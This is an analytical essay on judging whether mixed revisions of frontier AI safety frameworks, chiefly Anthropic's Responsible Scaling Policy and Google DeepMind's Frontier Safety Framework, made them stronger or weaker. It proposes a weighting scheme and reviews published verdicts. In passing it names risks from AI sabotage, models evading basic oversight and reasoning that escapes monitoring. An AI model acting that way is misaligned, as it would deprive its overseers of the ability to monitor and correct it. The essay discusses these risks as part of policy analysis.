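# Reaching a net verdict on a mixed revision of an AI safety framework

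## What a mixed revision is and why one verdict is hard to give

A frontier AI safety framework is a published policy in which a developer of advanced AI models sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published its first in September 2023, and other developers followed. Developers revise these policies often, and a single revision may be mixed, adding some safeguards while removing others. A net verdict is one judgement that the framework as a whole became stronger or weaker. It is hard to reach because the gains and losses usually concern different risks, bind the developer to different degrees and may take effect years apart, and the text provides no rule for weighing them against each other.

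### What a framework contains

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the non-profit safety organisation METR, compares the policies of the twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. All twelve policies include deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a provision for updating the policy. Eleven address model theft. Only nine define capability thresholds, the levels of model ability that trigger a required response, and eight set conditions for halting development.

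The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches one of them if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons to add expected harm on a severe scale. Staff run "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model is to a level. They set an alert threshold somewhat below the level, because a model could otherwise reach it between tests. If a model passes the alert threshold, the company prepares a response plan. If it reaches the level itself, two kinds of safeguard apply. Deployment safeguards, such as refusal training, monitoring and account moderation, make the capability hard to misuse through the product. Security measures protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who steals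 them can remove the other safeguards. Before an external release, a governance body inside Google must accept a written argument, called a safety case, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Reporting commitments differ a good deal between companies. Google DeepMind "aims" to inform governments when a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Governance clauses specify who makes decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously.

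The developer also has the right to amend its framework. At Anthropic, the same two officers propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that sits alongside the board. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record what changed, but it doesn't need the agreement of any regulator or customer.

Developers use this right often. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its framework on its policy page, dated between September 19, 2023 and May 26, 2026, and a ninth, version 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. Five of the nine date from 2026. Google DeepMind has published four versions since May 2024, seven to nine months apart.

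### One-way revisions and dominance

Here, a change is any single addition, removal or rewording that a reader can judge by itself as strengthening or weakening the framework. In a one-way revision, all the changes strengthen it or all of them weaken it, so the net verdict follows directly.

Anthropic's version 2.2 of May 2025 is about as clear a case of narrowing as exists. It changed the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard, the protections against weight theft that Anthropic requires once a model crosses certain thresholds. The earlier text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the standard. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It defined sophisticated insiders as those who have standing access to the systems that process the weights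 or can request temporary access. Anthropic must still guard against employees without such access. The new standard covers some of the insiders the old one covered and adds no others.

One text dominates another if it is no worse on any point and better on at least one. Here the old text dominates the new, so the revision weakened the framework. A reader can conclude this without a view on how dangerous insiders are.

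Dominance doesn't settle how large the loss is. Anthropic called the revision minor for two reasons. First, the CBRN danger that triggers ASL-3 involves large numbers of people with access to an unguarded model, which Anthropic thought more likely to come about through a universal jailbreak (a prompting trick that defeats the safeguards across the board) than through theft. The few employees able to steal a model therefore add little risk. Second, for the threshold on automated AI research, the company's main worry was sabotage by the AI system itself, which doesn't require theft. If all of this is right, the loss is close to zero, though still not a gain. On the other hand, the clause took effect soon, when Anthropic announced about a week later that it was applying ASL-3 protections for the first time.

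Anthropic's version 3.2 of April 2026 looks like the same case in reverse. The company lists three changes: the Long-Term Benefit Trust may now request external review of Risk Reports, it must approve the reviewers, and it receives regular briefings. Each change gives an overseer power or information and none takes any away, so judging by that list, the new text dominates the old.

A changelog can leave out the clauses that a revision loosened, as version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) shows. Its changelog has six entries, and none records a loosened clause. The two biggest are real gains. The company added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe, and which bring in assessment and mitigation earlier. For misuse risks, it also raised its recommended security from Level 2, on a scale from the research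 institute RAND, to a "Level 2+" with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. But a comparison with version 3.0 (2025) shows that other changes loosened the framework.

| Point | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN harm below "severe" | No threshold | Tracked level with assessment and mitigation | Stronger |
| Models able to evade basic oversight | Illustrative level, no criteria for acceptable risk | Tracked level with periodic risk assessments | Stronger |
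| Security for misuse thresholds | Level 2 | Level 2+ | Stronger |
| Reassessing a new version of a model | After any meaningful new capability or material gain in performance | Only if the company also believes the gain could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable | Weaker |
| First external release | Risk assessment, no stated exemption | Possible exemption for low-risk releases, such as to a few trusted testers | Weaker |
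| Model past the alert threshold but far from the critical level | Response plan may add capability assessments | Response plan may move the alert threshold | Weaker |
| Models whose dangerous reasoning escapes monitoring | Illustrative second level, research under way | No such level | Weaker |
| Yearly duty | Update the framework | Review the framework | Weaker |

Even this table leaves out a gain that is easy to miss. Version 3.0 introduced the conditions for accepting a risky model with "if, for example". Version 3.1 dropped "for example", which makes the conditions harder to replace with others.

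Some of the losses look slight. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind had already justified reassessment on the grounds that a capability gain might undermine its earlier reasoning, so the added condition may only describe how staff applied the old rule. Losing a yearly duty to update also looks minor, since a company can meet that duty with a cosmetic edit. The exemption for trusted testers seems more serious, because it can apply even to a model that has reached a threshold, provided the governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable.

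A researcher at GovAI, an AI governance institute, reviewed the revision in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* and judged it a meaningful improvement. The reviewer praises the new thresholds and the security level, and criticises the thin governance section and the lack of firm commitments to outside scrutiny. The reviewer doesn't criticise any of the loosened clauses, and counts the rewritten rules on reassessment as a gain in clarity. The overall verdict may well be right, but it can't rest on dominance, which would require the revision to be at least as good as the old version in every respect. Because the revision has some losses, a net verdict depends on how much weight each gain and loss gets, even if nobody states those weights.

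### The problem in symbols

A change has a direction *d*, which is +1 if it strengthens the framework and −1 if it weakens it. Three further quantities describe how much it matters:

- Bindingness, *b*, is how likely the clause is to change what the developer does when the clause applies, from 0 to 1.
- Severity, *s*, is how much harm is at stake in the risk that the clause addresses.
- Trigger probability, *t*, is the chance that the event which makes the clause apply, its trigger, occurs within a stated period.

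A revision is then a list of entries (*d*, *b*, *s*, *t*), and a net verdict is what comes out of a rule that turns the list into a single sign. The plainest rule multiplies and adds:

*N* = *d*₁*b*₁*s*₁*t*₁ + *d*₂*b*₂*s*₂*t*₂ + …

If *N* is positive, the framework became stronger. The product *b* × *s* × *t* can be read as a rough expected effect: the chance that the clause applies, times the chance that it then changes conduct, times the harm at stake. Some other rules do not let a gain on one point offset a loss on another.

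*G* is the sum of the products on the gaining side, *L* is the sum on the losing side, and *N* = *G* − *L*. In a one-way strengthening, which is the dominance case, *L* is zero and *N* is positive for any weights, as long as at least one gain counts for something. In a mixed revision, both sums have at least one entry, so someone free to choose the weights can make *N* positive by raising the severity of one gain far enough, or negative by doing the same for one loss. A verdict on a mixed revision therefore requires both the list of changes and some restriction on the weights.

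Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, from July 2026, is small enough to try this on. Two of its five changes have opposite effects. Anthropic must now disclose each redaction it makes in the public version of a Risk Report. But it now has to share the fully unredacted report with only 200 or more employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. Both clauses apply whenever a report comes out, so *t* is 1 for each over a year.

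The remaining numbers are invented. Suppose a reader gives the disclosure rule a severity of 2, because it helps everyone outside the company, and gives the narrower internal circulation a severity of 1 and a bindingness of 0.5. The loss is then 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5. The bindingness of the disclosure rule is harder to set. Anthropic notes in the changelog that its previous Risk Report already met the new standard, so the clause mostly guards against backsliding. At *b* = 0.2 the gain is 0.2 × 2 × 1 = 0.4, and this part of the revision weakened the policy. At *b* = 0.3 the gain is 0.6, and it strengthened the policy. The gain equals the loss at *b* = 0.25. Two people could agree on what both texts say and still choose values on opposite sides of 0.25, and it isn't obvious what evidence would change either person's mind.

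Another of the five changes has no agreed direction, so even its *d* is a judgement. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research so that a model does not cross it while overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. A critic can call this a higher bar for triggering safeguards, while Anthropic presents it as a better description of what the threshold was always meant to catch, the onset of dramatic self-improvement.

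### Who wants a single sign

Several groups need more than a list of changes to make their decisions, even though these difficulties might lead a reader to prefer publishing only the list.

Regulators face this question because of laws such as California's Senate Bill 53, which, as METR quotes it, requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with its own framework. Because the developer sets the standard, a regulator needs to know whether a revision weakened it, and whether to look more closely or ask legislators for a fixed standard. How directly a revision matters to regulators depends on the company. Anthropic handles the law's requirements in separate compliance documents, so weakening its main policy need not change what it commits to under the law, whereas the GovAI reviewer found no sign of a separate document at Google DeepMind.

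Employees use a framework to judge whether a practice that disappoints them is also a breach. Once version 2.2 was in force, an Anthropic engineer who noticed weak controls on colleagues with access to the weights could no longer report them as a violation of the ASL-3 standard. For reporting violations, the individual clause matters more than the net verdict, but staff deciding how far to trust the whole policy want the net verdict. Customers probably want little more than to know whether that verdict is positive or negative, since this is an easy way to compare suppliers. Large partners also have a more concrete interest, because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy.

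Journalists have to fit their verdict into a headline. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its whole policy with version 3.0, a heavily mixed revision. Engadget's headline, *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, summed it up in one verb. In its own announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it was reinforcing what had worked and adding transparency.

Whether a revision strengthens or weakens a framework overall can also affect other developers' obligations. Anthropic promises that if all its competitors at the most advanced level can show strong safety measures, it will match or exceed their overall "risk reduction posture" and delay its own models until it does. Anthropic would have to form a net judgement of each rival to apply that clause. Google DeepMind may accept a security level below its own recommendation if that level matches what others apply to models of similar capability, so a rival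 that loosens its standard and applies the looser one can lower the level that Google DeepMind has to meet.

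## Listing the changes: Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic published no itemised list of changes for version 3.0, its largest revision. Its changelog has eleven headed entries for version 2.0 of October 2024. For version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has only a note that the document is a comprehensive rewrite, with a link to the announcement. The announcement presents three new elements and explains what had gone wrong with the old policy, but it doesn't go through the old clauses. Anyone who wants a net verdict on the revision of 24 February 2026 has to list the changes first, and how they do so can determine the verdict before they weigh any changes.

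### The revision, change by change

GovAI researchers Williams and Freund compared the old and new policies point by point in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The table combines their comparison with the wording of the new policy and its predecessor, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

| Point | Old text (version 2.2) | New text (version 3.0) | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | "Public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Promise to delay in two competitive situations only | Weaker |
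| Security against theft by states | ASL-4 security standard at higher thresholds | RAND Security Level 4 as a recommendation to the whole industry; Anthropic commits itself to ASL-3 | Weaker |
| Thresholds for automated AI research | Two: doing an entry-level researcher's work, and dramatically speeding up AI progress | Only the higher one | Weaker |
| Argument owed at the lower research threshold | An "affirmative case" that Anthropic has mitigated the risks | No commitment; a "strong argument" recommended to the industry at the higher threshold | Weaker |
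| Safeguards for future models | Two capability levels ahead | One level ahead | Weaker |
| Radiological and nuclear risks | Included | Absent | Weaker |
| Regular risk reporting | Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports | Risk Reports every three to six months, with an overall assessment | Stronger |
| Plans for better safeguards | Broad standards with little detail | A public Roadmap of specific, non-binding goals | Stronger |
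| Sabotage by AI systems | No separate category | A category of its own | Stronger |
| Rivals' better safeguards | No promise to match them | "Significant effort" to match them at comparable cost, not necessarily with a delay | Stronger |
| Outside review | Expert input on assessments | Public review of a Risk Report under narrow conditions | Stronger |
| Approval by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | No veto of this kind | Both must approve if a comparison with rivals' risks plays a major role in going ahead | Stronger |

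Most of the argument has been about pausing. The old wording implied that Anthropic would stop if its safeguards fell behind its models. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress. In one, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the other, described earlier, every competitor at that level can show strong safety measures. Neither covers a close race in which one rival has poor safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, thinks this is the most likely situation. Williams and Freund add that it's unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet its remaining unconditional commitments.

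In the affirmative case, Anthropic had to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had mitigated them. It had to make this case once a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold, though it conceded that this was getting harder to rule out.

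A Risk Report covers all public models and any internal model that Anthropic thinks adds significant risk beyond them. The company must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, both for each threat and overall, and explain why the benefits justify it. If it goes ahead partly because other developers' models pose similar risks, it must also compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and is redacted so heavily that an outside researcher couldn't judge its conclusions.

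The table is still incomplete. Mowshowitz also notes that version 3.0 drops the checkpoints based on effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. A rule introduced in version 2.0 required Anthropic to carry out a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. He also thinks that version 3.0 removed some governance commitments on readiness and notification without replacing them.

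### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic has since changed several of these clauses again. The next table is based on the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It leaves out the three changes in version 3.4 discussed earlier: the duty to disclose redactions, the narrower internal circulation and the newest wording of the research threshold.

| Version | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
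| 3.1 (2 April 2026) | "Doubling" in the research threshold means the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity | Neutral or weaker |
| 3.1 | Anthropic may pause even where the policy doesn't require it | Neutral |
| 3.1 | New rule on using internal feedback on Risk Reports | Unclear |
| 3.2 (29 April 2026) | More oversight by the Trust, as described earlier | Stronger |
| 3.3 (26 May 2026) | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Mixed |
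| 3.3 | Fewer occasions for analysing a new model between Risk Reports | Slightly weaker |
| 3.3 | Minor changes of terminology | None |
| 3.4 (8 July 2026) | A Risk Report may describe the position up to 30 days before publication | Slightly weaker |
| 3.4 | Several outside reviewers may each read a different part of a report | Neutral or slightly weaker |

The clarification about doubling makes a real difference to when the threshold applies. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Two such years of progress in one year would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would probably achieve much less, because other inputs, such as computing power, also limit progress. A reader who took version 3.0 to mean productivity will think the clarification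 raised the bar and so weakened the policy. Anthropic says it never meant productivity, in which case the threshold stayed the same.

A single changelog entry in version 3.3 contains a mixed change. The old threshold for novel weapons required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19, while the new one requires consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. This lowers the level of harm required, which strengthens the policy. But the old threshold applied to a model that could "significantly help" a threat actor, and the new one applies only if the model can substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists from design through deployment, which seems to make the threshold harder to meet. Anthropic describes the whole revision as better tracking the threat it is concerned about. That may be true, but a reader can't tell from this description which of the two effects is larger.

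The sentence on pausing in version 3.1 adds little, since Anthropic itself describes it as a clearer statement of a freedom it already had. The company did slow down in November 2026. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reported a delay of at least six weeks in training the next one, which chief executive Dario Amodei presented as a proactive step and not a response to an incident. This is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes slow down without a rule that forces it to, but it could have done the same under version 3.0, so the sentence on pausing is not a gain.

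Two kinds of change are easy to miss in Anthropic's own summaries. Its policy page describes two updates in version 3.1, but the changelog lists a third, on internal feedback. In version 3.0 Anthropic promised comments on each Risk Report from "separate internal reviewers". In version 3.4 it promises to seek comprehensive internal feedback, without the word "separate". Anthropic can also change the goals in its Roadmap without issuing a new version of the policy. In April it replaced the goal of launching ambitious security research projects, which it had met, with more detailed goals for running them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it also completed a goal on finding weaknesses in its own safeguards on 6 October, almost three months early, and then removed it from the Roadmap. Both changes followed real progress, but a list built only from policy versions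 would also miss the change if Anthropic made a goal easier.

### How the list moves the verdict

The table for version 3.0 has six losses and six gains. Counting each row as one point gives a tie, but only because of how the changes happen to be divided into rows. Other defensible lists of the same changes give different results.

| How a reader lists the changes | Gains | Losses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
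| The twelve rows above | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Risk Reports split into three gains | 8 | 6 | +2 |
| Overlapping losses merged | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| ASL-3 protections and delay while leading counted as new | 8 | 6 | +2 |
| Risk Reports and the sabotage category treated as existing practice | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Pause and ASL-4 security left out, as promises Anthropic would not have kept | 6 | 4 | +2 |

A tally of gains and losses favors whichever side divides the changes more finely. A supporter can accurately list Risk Reports as three gains: a regular assessment of overall risk, coverage of internal models, and a public explanation of why Anthropic went ahead. A critic can likewise list the change to the pause as two losses, because the pause covered both training and deployment.

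The remedy is to make the values of the parts add up to the value of the whole. If a reader thinks the Risk Reports package is worth 0.6 on the earlier scale, then splitting it into three items means dividing that 0.6 among them, perhaps 0.2 each, so the sum *G* stays the same. This only works if the reader values the package before splitting it, or at least checks the total afterwards.

The losses also overlap. The lower research threshold mattered mainly because it triggered the affirmative case, so losing both may be a single loss. The ASL-4 security standard was one of the safeguards that the old policy reserved for more advanced models, so someone who counts both its removal and the shift from two levels ahead to one is partly counting the same thing twice. Merging each pair reduces the number of losses from six to four.

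Grouping changes together can also hide conflicts between them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, groups recent changes to the policy under five headings. One of them, "Redaction scope and transparency", probably covers both the duty to disclose redactions and the narrower circulation of unredacted reports, which move the policy in opposite directions. Each row should therefore contain only changes that go in the same direction, and should be split further only if its parts differ in severity or in when they apply.

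Two promises in version 3.0 mostly restate old ones. Anthropic commits to maintaining its ASL-3 protections whatever other companies do, but the old policy already required those protections, and they had been in force since May 2025. The only change is that the promise no longer depends on what rivals do, whereas the old policy's escape clause allowed it to. Anthropic also promises to delay while it has a clear lead. The old commitment covered that situation and many others, so counting the narrower promise as a gain would credit Anthropic for keeping part of what it had already promised.

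The sabotage category is harder to classify. It is new to the policy as a category, but the old affirmative case already dealt with models that pursue misaligned goals. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it also promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite. Risk Reports have a forerunner too, since Anthropic calls its Safeguards Report of May 2025 a "proto-Risk Report". Writing an existing practice into the framework is an improvement because it makes the practice harder to drop, but it is a smaller improvement than starting the practice.

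Readers of version 3.0 have disagreed about which baseline to compare it with. If the baseline is the old text as written, the loss of the pause is large. If it is the old text as Anthropic would have applied it, the loss may be small, because Williams and Freund already thought an actual pause unlikely. If it is the set of safeguards in force on the day of the revision, nothing was lost, because Anthropic lowered none of them.

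Using the text as it would have been applied rewards a developer for having been unreliable, because removing the old promise looks better the less anyone believed it. It also requires guessing how Anthropic would have acted in a situation that never arose. Using the text as written is also flawed, because it gives full credit for ASL-4 standards that Anthropic had never properly defined.

Either baseline can be reasonable if the reader treats both versions alike. It is a mistake to discount the old pause because Anthropic would probably have found a way round it, but take the new Roadmap at face value. A reader who compares expected conduct also needs to estimate how many of the Roadmap's goals Anthropic will meet and how candid its Risk Reports will be.

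The list of changes also depends on which earlier version 3.0 is compared with. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six, and in March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one. Both losses appear in a comparison with version 1.0 but not in a comparison with 2.2. Version 1.0 is probably the better baseline for someone asking in what direction the policy has moved since 2023.

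### Published verdicts

Anthropic says the rewrite keeps what worked and replaces what didn't. According to its announcement, the old policy led it to build better filters against weapons-related requests and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. The announcement then describes three problems. First, the capability thresholds were ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high, and even a long laboratory trial didn't settle the question. Second, governments moved slowly. Third, the safeguards required at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

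This verdict depends on Risk Reports, the Roadmap and the separation of company plans from industry recommendations. Anthropic treats the separation as an improvement in honesty, whereas the table above records it as a loss of security commitments. Anthropic's evidence on this point is weaker than it looks, because the announcement cites a RAND finding that Security Level 5 is not currently possible, but version 3.0 recommends Security Level 4 to the industry.

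Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, filled part of that gap in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post written in his own name. He argued that Anthropic had no plausible way to protect its models against state-backed attackers within about two years without pausing, or putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar, and he thought slowing down like this would be a bad idea for Anthropic. He also thought the old requirements distorted judgement inside the company, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have had such drastic consequences. In his view, goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, as resistance to jailbreaks had proved to be.

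Karnofsky calls the move away from implied unilateral pauses the biggest change in the revision and counts it as a gain. A commitment to pause would take effect when Anthropic first came to believe its systems were dangerous, which he expects to be well before it could convince anyone else. Reversing the direction of this one row changes the original count from six against six to seven against five. He and his critics disagree about *d*, the direction of the change, so agreeing on weights would not resolve their dispute.

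He also explained why Anthropic didn't just add the reports and the Roadmap and keep the old commitments. He thinks the Roadmap was incompatible with them, because staff need to know whether to work towards achievable goals or towards whatever would make the risk very low. He thinks Risk Reports could have coexisted with the old policy, but the people writing them would have been under constant pressure to reach convenient conclusions. If he is right, some of the gains depended on the losses. That supports the decision to revise, but it doesn't affect the net verdict, which compares the new text only with the old one and not with a better text that might have been possible.

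Williams and Freund began with a "rather negative" view of the revision and became more positive after studying it closely. At first they reacted mainly to the loss of the pause. They feared that it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that a report admitting high risk would never cause as much alarm as a real pause. Their later view rests on Risk Reports, the Roadmap and the fact that existing safeguards stayed in place. They also think it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain a commitment the company won't follow. The facts were the same throughout, but Williams and Freund seem to have stopped comparing the loss of the pause with what the old text implied and started comparing it with what Anthropic would probably have done. They also seem to have given the new documents more credit.

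They also expanded their list on 17 March, updating the article with more information about the promise to match rivals' safeguards, which they consider a valuable addition. Their verdict remains conditional. They say the net effect depends on how Anthropic implements the changes and on whether other companies use them as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. Readers cannot determine either by comparing the texts.

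Mowshowitz reached a negative verdict from two baselines. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, he accuses Anthropic of abandoning many earlier commitments, most importantly its commitment not to proceed when that would be dangerous. He objects partly because people had relied on those promises when making important decisions. This verdict rests mainly on the loss of the pause commitment, and later gains in transparency can do little to offset that loss because they don't undo decisions people made because of the old promise.

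In his second post, Mowshowitz judges version 3.0 as if it were a new document. He approves of the sabotage category and the veto for the board and the Trust, though he would like the veto to apply to every substantial increase in capability. The deciding factors for him are that the policy requires nothing to happen before Anthropic releases a model, and that Anthropic itself judges whether its argument for safety is strong. He also wants a research threshold between today's models and the very high threshold that remains, roughly where the one Anthropic removed was.

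He discounts nearly all the new commitments because the company can revise them at any time. That is a fair objection, but Anthropic could revise the old ones too, and did. If he discounted both sets equally, the loss of the pause commitment would count for less, as would the gains. This weakens the criticism of the text more than the charge of broken promises, which depends on what people reasonably believed rather than on how firmly the old text bound the company.

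Critics who replied to Karnofsky's post made much the same point about belief. One reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the link between dangerous capabilities and a pause, and said that people had chosen careers relying on that link. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, and that he would never have agreed that only the details of such a new kind of policy would change. A different objection was that if no company commits to showing that its risks are low before release, going ahead without such proof becomes normal practice among developers. That objection also concerns the pause, but it doesn't depend on anyone having been misled.

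In one of the friendlier replies, a commenter welcomed the move away from unilateral commitments but said they hadn't yet read the new policy, the Roadmap or the first Risk Report. That verdict rested on a single change, and so did a negative one in October. Nathan Calvin included version 3.0 in a list of complaints about Anthropic, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin's entry mentions only the abandoned commitments to slow down or stop.

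## Weighting by how binding a clause is

Bindingness, *b*, measures whether a clause changes what the developer does, which differs from whether the developer complies. Suppose a company would run a certain safety test in eight cases out of ten without any rule, and in nine out of ten with one. It complies 90 per cent of the time, but the rule makes a difference in only one case out of ten. In symbols:

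*b* = P(developer acts | clause and trigger) − P(developer acts | trigger, no clause)

Nobody can observe both probabilities in the same case, so a reader has to estimate *b* from the clause's wording and the arrangements around it.

### What makes a clause binding

The verb is the easiest part of a clause to check and probably the easiest to overrate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will "require" security controls once a model reaches the High capability threshold, but only that it "may seek" outside tests of its safeguards. Such differences mean something within one document. But version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy uses "we will" for a plan to complete ambitious security research projects, in a table column that, according to a footnote, only summarises plans set out elsewhere. The plan belongs to Anthropic's Roadmap, whose goals the company calls "not hard commitments".

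A precise clause is harder to satisfy without meeting its purpose. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical, its highest level of self-improvement, is whether a model delivers a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. People could dispute the measurement, but they would know what was being measured. The safeguards for a High model, by contrast, have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and two careful people could inspect the same safeguards and disagree about whether they do. But precise rules that specify methods can become outdated, which is the reason Anthropic gave in October 2024 for dropping a rule about using 1 per cent of computing power to draw out a model's abilities in testing.

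How far an exception lowers *b* depends on when it applies. An exception that covers a random 5 per cent of cases lowers it only slightly. But if the 5 per cent it covers are the only cases in which the developer would want to break the rule, the exception removes nearly all of the rule's effect.

How binding a clause is also depends on who decides whether the developer has complied. Under version 2.2, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer decided questions of interpretation. About once a year, an outside party reviewed whether Anthropic had followed the main procedures, but not whether the outcomes were safe. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints its members, can reject its advice and can decide without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them.

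A developer that breaks a published promise can lose its reputation, the trust of its staff and, where a law applies, money. Amending the promise first usually does less damage. Anthropic needs its board's approval to amend its framework, while at OpenAI the advisory group recommends changes and the leadership decides, as with any other decision. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI promised in very firm wording to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, so the clause may mainly serve as a deadline for writing its replacement.

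The scale below ranks clauses by how much a reader should expect them to change conduct, other things being equal. The distances between the steps are unknown.

| Step | What the developer has done | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommended something to the industry | Anthropic recommends controls on access to the most capable models that restrict even a company's chief executive |
| 2 | Reserved an option | OpenAI "may seek" outside stress tests of its safeguards |
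| 3 | Promised an effort | Anthropic will "strive to avoid" making Roadmap goals easier just because it can't meet them |
| 4 | Promised a result that it judges itself | OpenAI won't deploy a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
| 5 | Promised something that others can check | Anthropic won't impose non-disparagement terms that could stop staff raising safety concerns in public |
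| 6 | Come under a legal duty | A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes under California law |

An exception that covers the hard cases should move a clause down by at least one step. A clause that repeats what the developer already does has a low *b*, however binding its wording. Promises at step 5 are mostly about procedure and publication, because those are easiest to check. Promises to restrict a dangerous model are usually at step 4, where the developer judges its own performance.

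### Anthropic's pause commitment

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, Anthropic explained that it measured the danger of its models against a baseline that left out other companies' language models, because a catastrophic risk from someone else's model would not make the same risk acceptable in its own.

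The policy allowed substantial loosening only in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe, which AI itself would help to stop. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible. This narrow exception hardly lowers *b*, because it doesn't cover ordinary commercial competition.

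Williams and Freund say a much broader escape clause first appeared in the second version of Anthropic's policy. In version 2.2, it applies if another frontier developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic "might decide to lower" its required safeguards then, because it would add little to the risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. So Anthropic rejected the argument from rivals' models in a 2023 footnote and later accepted a version of it in another.

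Critics who say they relied on Anthropic's public statements had good grounds for reading the pause as a firm promise. Version 2.2 still opened with the public commitment quoted earlier, and in the body of the policy Anthropic said it would pause training if a new model matched one that needed ASL-3 security and that security wasn't ready. The policy also provided for withdrawing a released model and deleting its weights. The changelog for version 2.0, which describes the changes Anthropic considered most notable, doesn't mention the broader escape clause. In 2023 Anthropic had also said it expected most updates to be incremental.

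Williams and Freund think that breaking the promise by deploying a model without adequate safeguards would have brought heavy public scrutiny and possibly intervention by regulators. A promise like that can change a company's conduct long before it is triggered, because the company has a strong reason to get its safeguards ready in time.

The case for a low *b* is that the commitment might not have held when Anthropic actually had to stop. A pause hurts Anthropic most when rivals are close behind and keep going. At least one of those rivals probably lacks equivalent safeguards, so the escape clause probably applies too, and Anthropic would have decided for itself whether it did. Even without the escape clause, Anthropic could have amended the policy, as it did in February 2026. Version 2.2 also offered ways to avoid a pause, such as interim measures that were faster to put in place, and Anthropic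 wrote there that harsher restrictions "should rarely be necessary". Williams and Freund cite the escape clause as one reason they worried less than others about losing the commitment.

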